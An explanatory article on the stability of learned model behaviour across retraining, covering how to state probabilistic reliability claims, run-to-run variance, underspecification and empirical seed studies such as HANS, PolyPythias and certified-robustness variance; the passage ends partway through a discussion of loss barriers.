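# Stability of learned behaviour across retraining, and how to state reliability claims about it

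## What a reliability claim about retraining says

The stability of learned behaviour across retraining is the degree to which an AI system keeps behaving the same way when its developer trains it again. A modern AI system learns its behaviour through training rather than having it written line by line. Developers choose a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and an algorithm changes the weights in small steps until the outputs score well on examples or earn a high reward. The function with its final weights is the trained model. Parts of training are random, so a second run ends at different weights and sometimes at different behaviour, even if both models score the same on a test. When a developer says that a behaviour will "probably" persist after the next training run, that probability therefore has no definite value until someone states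 what stays the same in that run and what may change.

A *training recipe* is everything the developer specifies before training: the architecture (the layout of the function), the data, the objective, the settings and the code. A *training run* is one execution of a recipe and yields one trained model. The *seed* is the number that starts the random-number generators, and so fixes choices such as the initial weights and the order of the data. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the model saved during training. If the developer also saves the state of the training algorithm and of the random-number generators, training can resume from the checkpoint as though it had never stopped.

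Usage varies on whether a recipe includes the seed. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, include the seeds, so that a recipe contains everything needed to replicate an individual run and determines the model up to some uncontrollable random variation. The definition above leaves the seed out because the interesting question is what happens when only the seed changes.

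### This model, another run, another recipe

Suppose a company has trained an assistant to admit when it could not finish a task. Testers give the model 1,000 impossible tasks, and it admits failure on 990 of them. The test is good evidence that this model behaves well on tasks of that kind. It cannot show whether another run of the same recipe would also behave well, because that depends on how much runs differ and the test covers only one. If the company changes the recipe, say by adding another month of customer conversations to the data, it also needs to know how the new conversations affect the behaviour.

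People easily extend a claim about the tested model to its training recipe, partly because direct evidence about recipes is so expensive. König and colleagues point out that developers can train only once at the scale of the largest models, so they rely on cheaper experiments with smaller models to make design decisions. They describe carrying a result from one recipe to another as a problem of external validity. Experiments on smaller models cannot solve this problem without training at the larger scale to check the result.

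### The claim in symbols

Write the trained model as

M = T(F, U).

T is the training procedure, treated as a function that takes inputs and returns a model, M. F is the *fixed facts*, meaning everything that is the same in every run the claim covers, whether or not anyone knows it. U is everything that varies from run to run. Drawing U again while holding F fixed produces a new M. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) describes a similar setup, in which the final weights depend on the initial weights, the learning algorithm and the training data, and the object of study is a probability distribution over trained functions, given the algorithm and the data.

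F includes more than the developer would write down. If a tenth of the labels in the data are wrong and every run uses those data, the wrong labels are among the fixed facts. An undiscovered bug in the code is also a fixed fact.

To say that M behaves well, one needs a failure rate, which requires a set of inputs, a way of drawing from it, and a rule for what counts as a failure. The failure rate θ(M) is the probability that M fails on an input drawn from the set. (Machine-learning texts often use θ for a model's weights instead.) Choosing the rule can take more thought than one expects. For example, *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (Feng, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a model admits that its attempt at an arithmetic puzzle failed. It counts a finished answer in an invalid format as a non-admission, but excludes answers that are never finished. Changing the rule or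 the inputs can change θ even when the model stays the same.

The *retraining claim* is then

P(θ(M) ≤ ε | F) ≥ 1 − δ.

The claim means that, given the fixed facts F, another training run has a probability of at least 1 − δ of producing a model that fails on at most a fraction ε of the stated inputs. If ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, then in the long run at least 95% of such runs produce a model that fails on at most 2% of those inputs.

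ε is the failure rate tolerated within one model, and δ is the fraction of models allowed to exceed that rate. People confuse them because both are small numbers that measure failure. Suppose two recipes each have a failure rate of 1 per cent, averaged over runs. Under recipe A, every model fails on 1 per cent of inputs. Under recipe B, 99 models in 100 never fail, and the hundredth fails on every input. With ε = 0.02, recipe A satisfies the claim for any δ, including zero, but recipe B satisfies it only if δ is at least 0.01. A company's customers would see occasional errors with any model from A, but would see errors every time with the failing model from B.

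A low average failure rate gives some protection against bad runs. If the mean failure rate over runs is m, then by Markov's inequality the probability that a run's failure rate is ε or more is at most m/ε. With a mean of 1 per cent and ε = 0.1, up to one run in ten could have a failure rate of 10 per cent or more. That is a weak guarantee when the company is about to deploy one model to everybody.

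### What varies from run to run

The speaker must say what belongs in F. There are several candidates for U. A model trained from scratch starts with random *initial weights*, which depend on the seed. The seed also sets the *data order*, which determines which examples affect the model before it has been trained on the rest. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own randomly *sampled outputs*, as the algorithm strengthens those that earn reward. *Floating-point arithmetic* introduces rounding errors. A computer rounds after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum, and parallel processors do not always add in the same order. Finally, a developer may *change the data or settings*, but even a small edit means the new run belongs to a different recipe.

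Experiments can separate these sources and show how much a claim depends on F. In one set of runs, Feng and colleagues changed the seed, which altered the order of the puzzles and the sampled outputs but not the starting model. In another, they kept the seed and changed only how the hardware split each batch of examples, which affects training only through rounding. They also restored a complete checkpoint from step 150 of a 300-step run and varied only the outputs sampled after it. All of these changes altered the final behaviour, but they support different claims. For the continuations from step 150, the fixed facts include the whole first half of training, so their spread is weak evidence of how much complete retrainings would differ. When the researchers repeated a run with the same seed and the same execution details, all five repeats matched bit for bit. U was then empty, so the probability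 in the claim could only be 0 or 1.

Hagmann, Meier and Riezler (2023), in *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research*, object to removing every source of noise so that others can reproduce a result exactly, because the conclusions then cover only one training configuration on one test set. *Experimental Standards for Deep Learning in Natural Language Processing Research* (2022) passes on the advice to vary as many sources of randomness as possible. For a retraining claim, the study should vary everything that will vary when the developer actually retrains, but need not vary anything else. A company that will use the same data next time can leave the data in F, but one that collects new data every month cannot, because a reassuring figure from ten new seeds on last month's data does not measure how the behaviour changes with new data.

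### Why small differences can matter

Rounding errors or a reshuffled dataset can alter behaviour that people care about, partly because of *underspecification*, the condition in which many different models do equally well on the training objective and the test score. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, compare it to a system of equations with more unknowns than independent equations. For example, x + y = 10 has infinitely many solutions, and checking only the sum does not distinguish them. Similarly, a training process that selects only for performance on familiar data returns an arbitrary one of the models that do well on that data. The researchers tested such models with inputs designed to probe particular behaviours and found that models trained identically except for the seed can rely on different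 shortcuts.

*Path dependence* is the sensitivity of the final model's behaviour to the details of how training went. The Alignment Forum post *path dependence in ml inductive biases* distinguishes variance across runs that differ only in the seed from sensitivity to small changes in the setup, such as differences in code between two laboratories following broadly the same approach. In the notation above, seed variance comes from redrawing U with F fixed, while the laboratories differ in F. The post groups these and several related properties together on the hypothesis, which it describes as unproven, that they are correlated. If they are not, a recipe could give very steady behaviour across seeds but quite different behaviour after a trivial edit.

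There is good evidence that training history can leave traces in the trained network. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) shows that tiny disturbances early in training make otherwise identical runs diverge. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, Mutlu (2026) gave pairs of small image classifiers identical starting weights, taught them the same tasks in opposite orders, and then trained both on a common mixture. In 16 of 20 pairs, the two networks' final performance was close enough to meet a preset criterion, but they still disagreed on about 3.1 per cent of predictions.

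A training objective is underspecified when many solutions satisfy it equally well, and training is path dependent when the solution reached depends on the particular run. A recipe can have an underspecified objective but little path dependence. If the algorithm strongly favours one of the equally good solutions, every run will reach it. A claim that the resulting behaviour is stable across retraining can then be true even though the objective does not require that behaviour, but the behaviour may not survive a change of algorithm.

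### Frequency and credence

The P in the retraining claim can be a frequency, meaning the share of good runs among very many runs with the same fixed facts. It can also be a credence, meaning a person's degree of confidence, which may be partly about F itself. The two are easy to confuse because they obey the same arithmetic.

Suppose a developer has credence 0.9 that the training data are sound. If they are, every run gives a good model, one with θ(M) ≤ ε. If they are not, every run gives a bad one. The probability that the next run is good is therefore 0.9. The probability that the next ten runs are all good is also 0.9, because the runs are either all good or all bad. The frequency of good runs is thus either 1 or 0, and the developer does not know which. Someone who takes 0.9 for that frequency and treats the runs as independent draws will wrongly compute the probability of ten good runs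 as 0.9^10, or about 0.35.

One good run is enough to show that retraining on these data gives good runs, so the developer would learn nothing from nine more. The probability of a good run on new data stays at 0.9, as long as the soundness of one dataset carries no information about the soundness of the next. (If the same contractor labels both, the probability should rise a little.) Suppose δ = 0.05. If the present data are in F, the retraining claim is either true or false, and the developer should have credence 0.9 in it before any run. If every run instead gets new data, from a process that delivers sound data nine times in ten, the frequency of good runs is 0.9. The claim is then false, because 0.9 is below the required 0.95.

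Data faults that recur in every training run do occur in practice. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin-lesion classifier that relied heavily on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. If the ink predicts the label throughout the data, retraining with a new seed should reproduce the defect. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure and distinguish it from underspecification because structural failures would affect identically trained models in the same way.

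Most cases will lie somewhere between runs that are all good or all bad together and runs that are independent. Suppose a developer has a credence of 0.9 that the data are sound, and that sound data give a good model with probability 0.95 and unsound data with probability 0.45. The next run is then good with probability 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.9. The probability that the next ten runs are all good is about 0.54, and a single good run raises the credence in sound data only to 0.95. Three developers could therefore all give a probability of 90 per cent that the next run is good, but give 0.35, 0.54 and 0.9 that the next ten all are.

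In all these versions the runs are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information, so past and future runs can be treated alike. (In causal inference, and in the paper by König and colleagues, the same word means that treatment and control groups do not differ systematically.) Exchangeable runs need not be independent, because an unknown fact that they share can make their results correlated. For example, *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026), a study of small language models trained in many configurations with two seeds each, warns that errors may be correlated because configurations share data streams, and that two seeds are too few to estimate the correlation.

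### The run as the unit of evidence

A test of a model usually contains hundreds or thousands of prompts, but together they count as only one observation for a claim about other training runs. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) describes the general mistake of treating repeated measurements of one run as independent, which is called pseudoreplication. Its example is a network simulation that sends a million packets in one run, which gives the researcher one experimental unit observed a million times. The paper recommends reducing each independent run to one number and doing the statistics on those numbers.

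A short derivation shows what the mistake costs. Think of the result on each prompt as the sum of an average over all runs, a deviation common to the whole run, and a remainder peculiar to that prompt. Let σ²(run) be the variance of the common deviation and σ²(prompt) the variance of the remainder. An average over R runs with n prompts each contains R independent run deviations and Rn independent remainders, so its variance is

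σ²(run)/R + σ²(prompt)/(Rn).

Extra prompts shrink only the part with n in it.

Suppose a model shows the behaviour on 60 per cent of inputs, and the standard deviation between runs is 0.2. These values are realistic, since Feng and colleagues found a mean of 0.628 and a standard deviation of 0.185 across 20 runs. A yes-or-no result with a rate of 0.6 has variance 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so testing 1,000 prompts estimates this one model's rate with a standard error of about √(0.24/1,000), or 0.015. If the same figure is used to estimate the average over runs, its standard error is about 0.2.

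| Runs | Prompts per run | Standard error if one ignores run-to-run variation | Standard error for the average over runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.015 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 100,000 | 0.0015 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.015 | 0.065 |

Testing the same model on a hundred times as many prompts barely reduces the error, while spreading the original 1,000 prompts over ten runs cuts it by two thirds. Predicting a particular further run from one run is harder, since both deviate from the average and their difference has a standard deviation of about 0.28. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) therefore treats a gap between two runs as larger than run-to-run variation only when it reaches about twice the standard deviation of such a difference. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) uses nearly the same threshold, 2.77 times the between-run standard deviation.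 With a between-run standard deviation of 0.2, that threshold is 0.55, so if one model admitted failure on 30 per cent of inputs and another on 80 per cent, the gap would not show that their recipes differ.

The formula can understate uncertainty in two ways. First, it assumes that the Rn remainders are independent, which they are not if the tester samples many outputs for each prompt. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) therefore groups each prompt with its paraphrases and everything generated from it. For one of its measurements, counting the outputs separately would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold. Second, testers usually give every run the same prompts, so if those prompts happen to be unusually hard, adding runs will not average out the resulting error. Hagmann and colleagues handle such designs by splitting the total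 variance into a component for the test sentences, one for each source of training variation, and a residual.

Variation between training runs is not always larger than test sampling error, so one has to measure it. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) put the sampling error of their 1,000-item Greek benchmark at 3.4 points either way, while three seeds scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. *From transcription to semantic corpus analysis* (2026) reports that retraining a model of Latin sentences adds variability comparable to that of test sampling. However, it compares the standard deviation across three seeds with the half-width of a 95 per cent interval, which is about two standard errors, so in like units the variation between seeds is larger than "comparable" suggests.

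A single run cannot show which situation applies, because σ²(run) appears only as a difference between runs. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* used one seed per configuration and so had no estimate of run noise. It inferred one from the spread of the effects it was trying to measure. The inferred error was several times larger than the one that repeated runs later implied, so in this case the guess was too cautious. The intervals that usually accompany a released checkpoint are too narrow. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* observes that such intervals in published work, including its authors' own, reflect the sampling of test items but leave out the variation from training.

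## Language models trained again with new seeds

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. During *pretraining*, the model learns to predict words in a very large body of text. During *fine-tuning*, it trains further on a smaller set of examples, often for a single task. A new seed at either stage gives a different model, but repeating fine-tuning takes much less compute, and much of the early evidence comes from repeated fine-tuning runs.

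### One hundred fine-tuning runs

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Every run started from the same pretrained weights and used the same examples from MNLI, a large collection of labelled sentence pairs. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and in the initial weights of a small classifier on top of BERT.

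All 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on new MNLI pairs. The researchers then gave them HANS, a test designed to catch models that rely on superficial cues such as word overlap. A model that relies on word overlap labels a sentence as following from another whenever it reuses the other's words, so it wrongly labels "the lawyer visited the doctor" as following from "the doctor visited the lawyer". On pairs with the subject and object swapped in this way, where guessing would score 50 per cent, the models' accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 per cent, with a mean of 19 per cent and a standard deviation of 17 points.

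Some of the models' mistakes were very stable. Nearly all of the models labelled "the senators helped the managers" as following from "the senators were helped by the managers", and none got more than 4 per cent of such passives right. If 100 independent runs produce no exception, we can be 95 per cent confident that exceptions occur in at most about 3 per cent of runs. A developer starting from the same BERT could therefore predict with some confidence that the next model would get these passives wrong, but could predict very little about how it would handle swapped subjects and objects.

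Researchers had seen similar variation in small networks on artificial tasks. McCoy and colleagues cite an experiment by Weber and colleagues (2018) in which 50 networks all scored above 99 per cent on familiar problems, but their scores on one unfamiliar set ranged from nearly 0 to over 90 per cent. The training data in such experiments deliberately left out certain kinds of example. The variation also appeared with MNLI, which consists of natural sentences that nobody had chosen to mislead the models.

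Models with similar MNLI scores can behave very differently on other tests, because a model that relies on word overlap and a model that works out who did what to whom give the same answer to most ordinary sentence pairs. If they disagree on one MNLI pair in a hundred, their scores differ by at most one percentage point, so neither the test nor the training objective strongly favours the better model. But on a test made up entirely of pairs where they disagree, one could score 100% and the other 0%.

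McCoy and colleagues' explanation is essentially underspecification, meaning that training can reach many equally good solutions. Later work on the same 100 models supports this. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites a finding by Juneja and colleagues (2022) that the models that do well on word-overlap examples and those that fail on them lie in separate basins, or low-error regions in the space of possible weights. As remedies, McCoy and colleagues propose using models with stronger built-in preferences for certain solutions or training on data that cover more kinds of sentence.

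### Stress tests across seeds

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate the problem with an epidemic model that has only two unknown numbers: β, the rate at which infected people pass on the disease, and D, the number of days a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts can determine only that difference. Suppose it is 0.2 per day. If β = 0.3 and D = 10, the standard equations predict that about 30 per cent of the population will be infected at the peak. If β = 0.7 and D = 2, they predict about 4.5 per cent. Both pairs fit the early data equally well, and the pair a fitting procedure returns depends on its starting values.

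The researchers retrained several kinds of large neural network with new seeds to see whether the copies behaved the same way on *stress tests*, which are tests of particular behaviours. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger model, BiT, from a single pretrained checkpoint. The stress tests used damaged versions of the ImageNet test photographs and a separate set, ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings.

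| Test images | ResNet-50, mean accuracy (standard deviation) | BiT, mean accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Across ResNet-50 runs, accuracy on pixelated images varied more than twenty times as much as ordinary accuracy, while accuracy under changed brightness varied about three times as much. A developer could not have avoided the bad runs by keeping the model with the best ordinary accuracy, because ordinary accuracy was only weakly related to accuracy on the damaged images.

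The medical results are more mixed. The scores of ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease varied more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test. The unfamiliar set had only 287 images, against 3,712 in the standard test, and small sets give noisier scores, but the difference remained after the researchers allowed for this (p = 0.007). Among ten models that classify skin conditions, accuracy varied more than sampling noise would explain for only one of the four skin types tested, and the evidence there was modest (p = 0.03).

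For language, researchers pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each of the five models 20 times. On one task, scoring how similar two sentences are, all 100 models did about equally well, with a correlation between 0.87 and 0.90 with human scores. The stress test measured how each model's score for a pair such as "a woman is walking" and "a doctor is walking" changed when "a man" replaced "a woman". The researchers then correlated the resulting gender association of each profession with the percentage of women in that profession in the United States. This correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the 100 models, so some relied on gender stereotypes much more than others did.

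This design also gives an idea of how much variation McCoy and colleagues missed by starting every run from the same BERT. D'Amour and colleagues compare the variation between pretrained models with the variation among fine-tunings of one pretrained model, and obtain an F statistic of 9.66 for the gender measure. With 20 fine-tunings per pretrained model, F is roughly 1 + 20r, where r is the variance due to the pretraining seed divided by the variance due to the fine-tuning seed. So r is about 0.43, and the pretraining seed accounts for about 30 per cent of the total variance. Five pretrained models are too few for a precise figure, but the result suggests that experiments which repeat only fine-tuning understate how much complete retrainings would differ, as McCoy and colleagues suspected.

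### Repeating pretraining

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides a much larger set of repeated pretraining runs. The researchers trained nine new copies of the Pythia language model at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters (weights). With the five existing models, that made 50 runs, ten for each size. The seed changed the initial weights and the batches of text. The training code shuffles documents before cutting them into sequences of fixed length, so each run used sequences that no other run used, although all the runs used the same documents.

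The researchers found training "largely stable" for most of the runs. Models of the same size reached similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests, and larger models did better regardless of the seed. Information about grammar and meaning also appeared in the models' internal representations at about the same point in training.

Individual answers were much less stable than average scores. The researchers measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's κ, which is 1 when two models always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. On two sets of science questions, κ was about 0.5 at the end of training. If there are four options and models choose each equally often, chance agreement is 25 per cent, so a κ of 0.5 means two models give the same answer about 62 per cent of the time. Some of the disagreement may come from guessing, since models this small have not learned many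 of the answers.

Two of the 50 runs went wrong: the 410-million-parameter models with seeds 3 and 4. Both had sudden spikes in training loss (the error that training is meant to reduce) and ended with unusually low accuracy. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) identifies the same two models by comparing the probabilities that the finished models assign to text.

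Van der Wal and colleagues also looked for warning signs in the weights. They summarised the weights at each checkpoint with statistics such as their average size and spread, and used a statistical model to sort the checkpoints into five states. Normal runs passed through the states in order, while the two outliers skipped a state and later fell back to an earlier one. The outliers began to deviate long before their test scores dropped. But the method predicted a run's final accuracy reliably only after at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, so it would have saved little of the computation used by a bad run.

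Such failures could be rare or common, since two failures in ten runs are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true rate anywhere from about 3 to 56 per cent. The data also do not show that larger models fail more often, because two failures placed at random among the 50 runs would land in the same size group about 18 per cent of the time. All the models are very small by current standards. Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten 7-billion-parameter models trained by Madaan and colleagues (2024), but the intermediate checkpoints for those models are not public.

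### How far apart the predictions are

Accuracy records only whether an answer is right. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, instead compare everything that two models predict. A language model reads text as a series of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token. If two models assign the probabilities p(s) and q(s) to token s, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is

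KL(p‖q) = Σ p(s) log [p(s)/q(s)],

where the sum runs over all tokens. It is 0 when the two models agree exactly, and grows as q gives less probability to tokens that p considers likely. For example, suppose one model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and everything else 0.1, while another gives 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence is 0.9 log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23 with natural logarithms. Both models would still choose "Paris" as the likeliest word.

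Fehlauer and colleagues averaged this quantity over pairs of PolyPythias models of the same size and over 4,662 tokens of text. They found four phases:

- Until about step 16, all the models give nearly equal probability to every token, and their divergence hardly changes.
- Between steps 16 and 256, the models learn how common each token is. Since they all learn the same frequencies, they quickly become more alike.
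- Between steps 256 and 2,000, they begin to use the preceding text, and each does so in its own way. The divergence rises sharply.
- After step 2,000, the models slowly become more alike again. Larger models do this faster, while the smallest end about as far apart as they began.

The models' predictions of real text improved throughout, even while the models were moving apart. This is possible because two models can both approach a target from different directions. At the beginning they were similar mostly because neither had learned anything. (Whether the early differences also settle the final behaviour is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

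By the end of training, the models agreed well on common tokens and on grammatical words such as "the", but less well on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, they were further apart than at the start. A low average divergence therefore gives little assurance to a developer who cares about statements on an unusual subject.

Larger models may converge better than these results indicate. To save computation, Fehlauer and colleagues used only seeds 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. Seed 3, one of the two outliers at 410 million parameters, is in four of the ten possible pairs.

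A small KL divergence between two models limits how differently they can behave at a single token. By Pinsker's inequality, their probabilities for any set of next tokens differ by at most √(KL/2), which is 0.1 when the divergence is 0.02. But the divergences add up over a response. If they average 0.02 per token over 100 tokens, the total is 2 and the bound is 1, which allows any difference in probability. Two models could therefore be very similar at each token and still differ a good deal in how often they refuse a request, for example.

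### The case that seeds hardly matter

Jordan (2024), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, argues that most differences in accuracy between seeds are an illusion caused by the limited size of the test set. He trained a small image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled images. After 64 passes through the training data, the average accuracy was 94.42 per cent, and the best run scored 1.4 points higher than the worst, a gap that people competing on benchmarks would take seriously.

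Jordan then split the 10,000 test images into two halves. If some seeds really gave better models, a model that did well on the first half should also do well on the second. Instead, the top quarter of models on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, and the best model on the first half was no better than average on the second.

The explanation concerns whether errors on different images go together. For a test of n images, let eᵢ be 1 if a run gets image i wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The variance of the error rate across runs is

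(1/n²) [Σ Var(eᵢ) + Σ Cov(eᵢ, eⱼ)],

where the second sum covers all pairs of different images. If a mistake on one image carries no information about mistakes on others, the covariances are zero. The variance that remains shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so on a large enough test all the models would score the same. Jordan gives an example of two images, one of which 36.2 per cent of runs classified correctly and the other 60.7 per cent. If the errors are independent, 21.97 per cent of runs should get both right, and 21.83 per cent did.

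The spread of scores on the whole test was almost exactly what independent errors would produce. Jordan subtracted the part due to those errors to estimate how much accuracy would vary on unlimited new images of the same kind. The estimated standard deviation was 0.033 percentage points, compared with 0.149 on the actual test. For 1,000 classifiers trained on ImageNet, the estimate was 0.034.

He also offers a way to estimate the spread without retraining. It assumes the models are *calibrated* as a group, so that if 30 per cent of runs call each of a set of pictures a cat, about 30 per cent of those pictures are cats. For tasks with two possible answers, the variance across runs on a test of n examples is then approximately the error rate divided by 2n, as long as true accuracy hardly varies between runs. With an error rate of 10 per cent and 10,000 test examples, the standard deviation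 across seeds should be about 0.22 points. A much larger spread would suggest that some of the models are truly better than others.

Jordan's result is strong evidence about average accuracy on familiar inputs. Repeated training can hardly provide better evidence for the claim that another run of his CIFAR-10 recipe will misclassify at most 6 per cent of similar images.

It does not follow that the models behave alike on any particular input. A model from this recipe has a 36 per cent chance of classifying the first of Jordan's two example images correctly, and independence only means that luck on one image averages out against luck on others. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, find the same pattern in language models. They fine-tuned a model called RoBERTa-large with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no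 questions, accuracy averaged 85 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.24 points, yet two runs gave different answers to about 5 per cent of the questions. (Their most striking example, a task called MRPC, cannot be right as printed. They report an average accuracy of 90 per cent but say that two runs were both correct only 52 per cent of the time, and two models with that accuracy must both be correct at least 80 per cent of the time.)

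Averaging over many test sentences does not stabilise a score when a single learned habit decides many answers at once. In the HANS test, a model that ignores word order will get nearly every swapped sentence wrong. If errors were independent, a mean accuracy of 19 per cent on 100 such sentences would give a standard deviation of at most 3.9 points across runs. McCoy and colleagues observed 17 points. The average covariance between errors divided by their average variance measures this dependence. It is about 0.000005 for Jordan's CIFAR-10 models and roughly 0.19 for the swapped sentences.

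Jordan's exceptions fit this explanation. When he fine-tuned the larger version of BERT 1,000 times on MRPC, the estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was 2.08 points, nearly all of the 2.24 points observed. His ImageNet models also differed more on unfamiliar images. On a set of sketches, the standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.257 points, and the variance was 58 times that on ordinary photographs. That standard deviation is small, so unfamiliar inputs alone do not produce differences as large as those on HANS. Accuracy on the inputs must also depend on something that some runs learn and others do not.

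### Certified robustness

The largest differences of this kind occur in a property that ordinary training hardly constrains. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small image classifiers with different seeds on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They then used a program called α,β-CROWN to try to prove that a model gives the same answer to every image whose pixels each differ from those of an input x by at most a permitted change ε. Such a proof, called a certificate, covers infinitely many images, so testing examples one by one could not establish the same result.

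Le and Cao tried to certify 100 test images for each model. At ε = 0.007, they certified 54.3 per cent of them on average, but the standard deviation between models was 28.9 points (28.8 in one passage of the paper). They report a gap of 83 points between the best and worst models. The standard deviation of ordinary accuracy was 0.057 points.

If certification succeeded or failed independently for each image, the standard deviation on 100 images could be at most about 5 points. The models therefore do differ, and Jordan's result does not carry over. Le and Cao found further support with Jordan's split-half test, which divided the 100 images into two halves. The number of images certified for a model in one half had a correlation of 0.97 or more with the number in the other, so on MNIST, seeds that did well on one half also tended to do well on the other.

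A simple classifier shows how accuracy can stay the same while robustness varies. It multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the results, and answers according to whether the total is positive or negative. Changing every pixel by ε can shift the total by up to ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Suppose some pixels at the edge of the image are zero in every training image. Their weights never affect the total during training, so basic gradient descent leaves them at their random initial values, which depend on the seed. Two models can then give identical answers on all normal images, while the one with larger edge weights is much easier to fool by changing those pixels. Real networks are more complicated, but retraining them with a new seed can also change how far the same correctly classified images lie from the boundary between two answers.

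The choice of ε makes the differences look especially large. Nearly every image is certified under every model when ε is tiny, and almost none is when ε is large. In between, a moderate difference in the distance from the models' boundaries to the images can change the result for most of the test images. The standard deviation was 22.3 points at ε = 0.006, where the average was 81.6 per cent, and 20.5 points at ε = 0.008, where the average was 22.3 per cent. The figure of 28.9 comes from the level between these two.

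The comparison with accuracy also exaggerates the contrast. Le and Cao stopped each training run when its test accuracy reached 99.4 per cent, so the final accuracies were bound to be close. The models may also have had different amounts of training as a result, which could account for some of the variation in robustness. α,β-CROWN had five minutes per image, and if it ran out of time, the image did not count as certified, even if the model was robust there. Some of the spread could therefore reflect how easy each network is to analyse.

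On a second dataset, photographs of the surface of Mars with or without frost, the standard deviation of certified robustness was between 4.9 and 11.8 points, depending on ε. The correlation between halves fell as low as 0.31, from which Le and Cao conclude that a seed that does well on one half cannot be relied on to do well on the other. This is weak evidence, because with ten models a correlation of 0.31 has a 95 per cent interval from about −0.4 to 0.8. At that ε the standard deviation was 5.9 points, not much more than the 4.9 that chance could produce if results on 100 images were independent, so there may have been little real difference between the models.

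Le and Cao also compare their standard deviations with the improvements reported in eleven papers on certified robustness, none of which gives a confidence interval. The largest improvement is 9.85 points, and they argue that gains of this size are unconvincing. The papers should report how much their results vary. But Le and Cao trained their ten models only to classify correctly, while several of the methods they criticise train the model to be robust. Training for robustness may make it vary less between seeds, and Le and Cao's experiment does not measure that effect.

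They advise against choosing the seed with the most certificates, because that mistakes luck for an improvement in the method. This is good advice for someone comparing methods. A company that only wants to deploy one robust digit classifier could reasonably pick the best of the ten, since the certificates are proofs about that model and its advantage seems to extend to new digits. But the certificates don't apply to a retrained model, so the company would have to certify the model again whenever it retrained.

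## When in training the outcome is settled

Two training runs that use the same recipe may produce models that behave differently, either because they started from different weights or because of something that happened later in training. If a behaviour is settled early, a checkpoint from the middle of a run is good evidence about the finished model, but if it can still change near the end, the developer has to wait until then to assess it. To find out when a behaviour is settled, researchers copy a model partway through training, change something in one copy, and then finish training both.

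### Disturbing one of two identical runs

Kwok and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10 to some step t, copied it, and added a small disturbance to the weights of one copy. Both copies then finished training on the same images in the same order, with deterministic arithmetic. Without the disturbance, the two copies ended up identical, so any difference at the end must come from the disturbance. In earlier experiments, Frankle and colleagues (2020) gave the copies different random noise from step t onwards. That is closer to ordinary retraining, but it cannot isolate the effect of a change at a single step.

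The researchers compared the finished copies in four ways. The simplest is the distance between the two sets of weights, but networks with very different weights can compute similar functions. The second is the *loss barrier*. If W and W′ are the final weights and ℓ is the training loss, one can mix the models by averaging their weights in proportions α and 1 − α. The barrier is the largest value, over all α between 0 and 1, of

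ℓ(αW + (1 − α)W′) − αℓ(W) − (1 − α)ℓ(W′).

If both models have a loss of 0.1 and the model halfway between them has a loss of 2.0, the barrier is at least 1.9. Researchers usually treat two models with almost no barrier between them as lying in the same basin.

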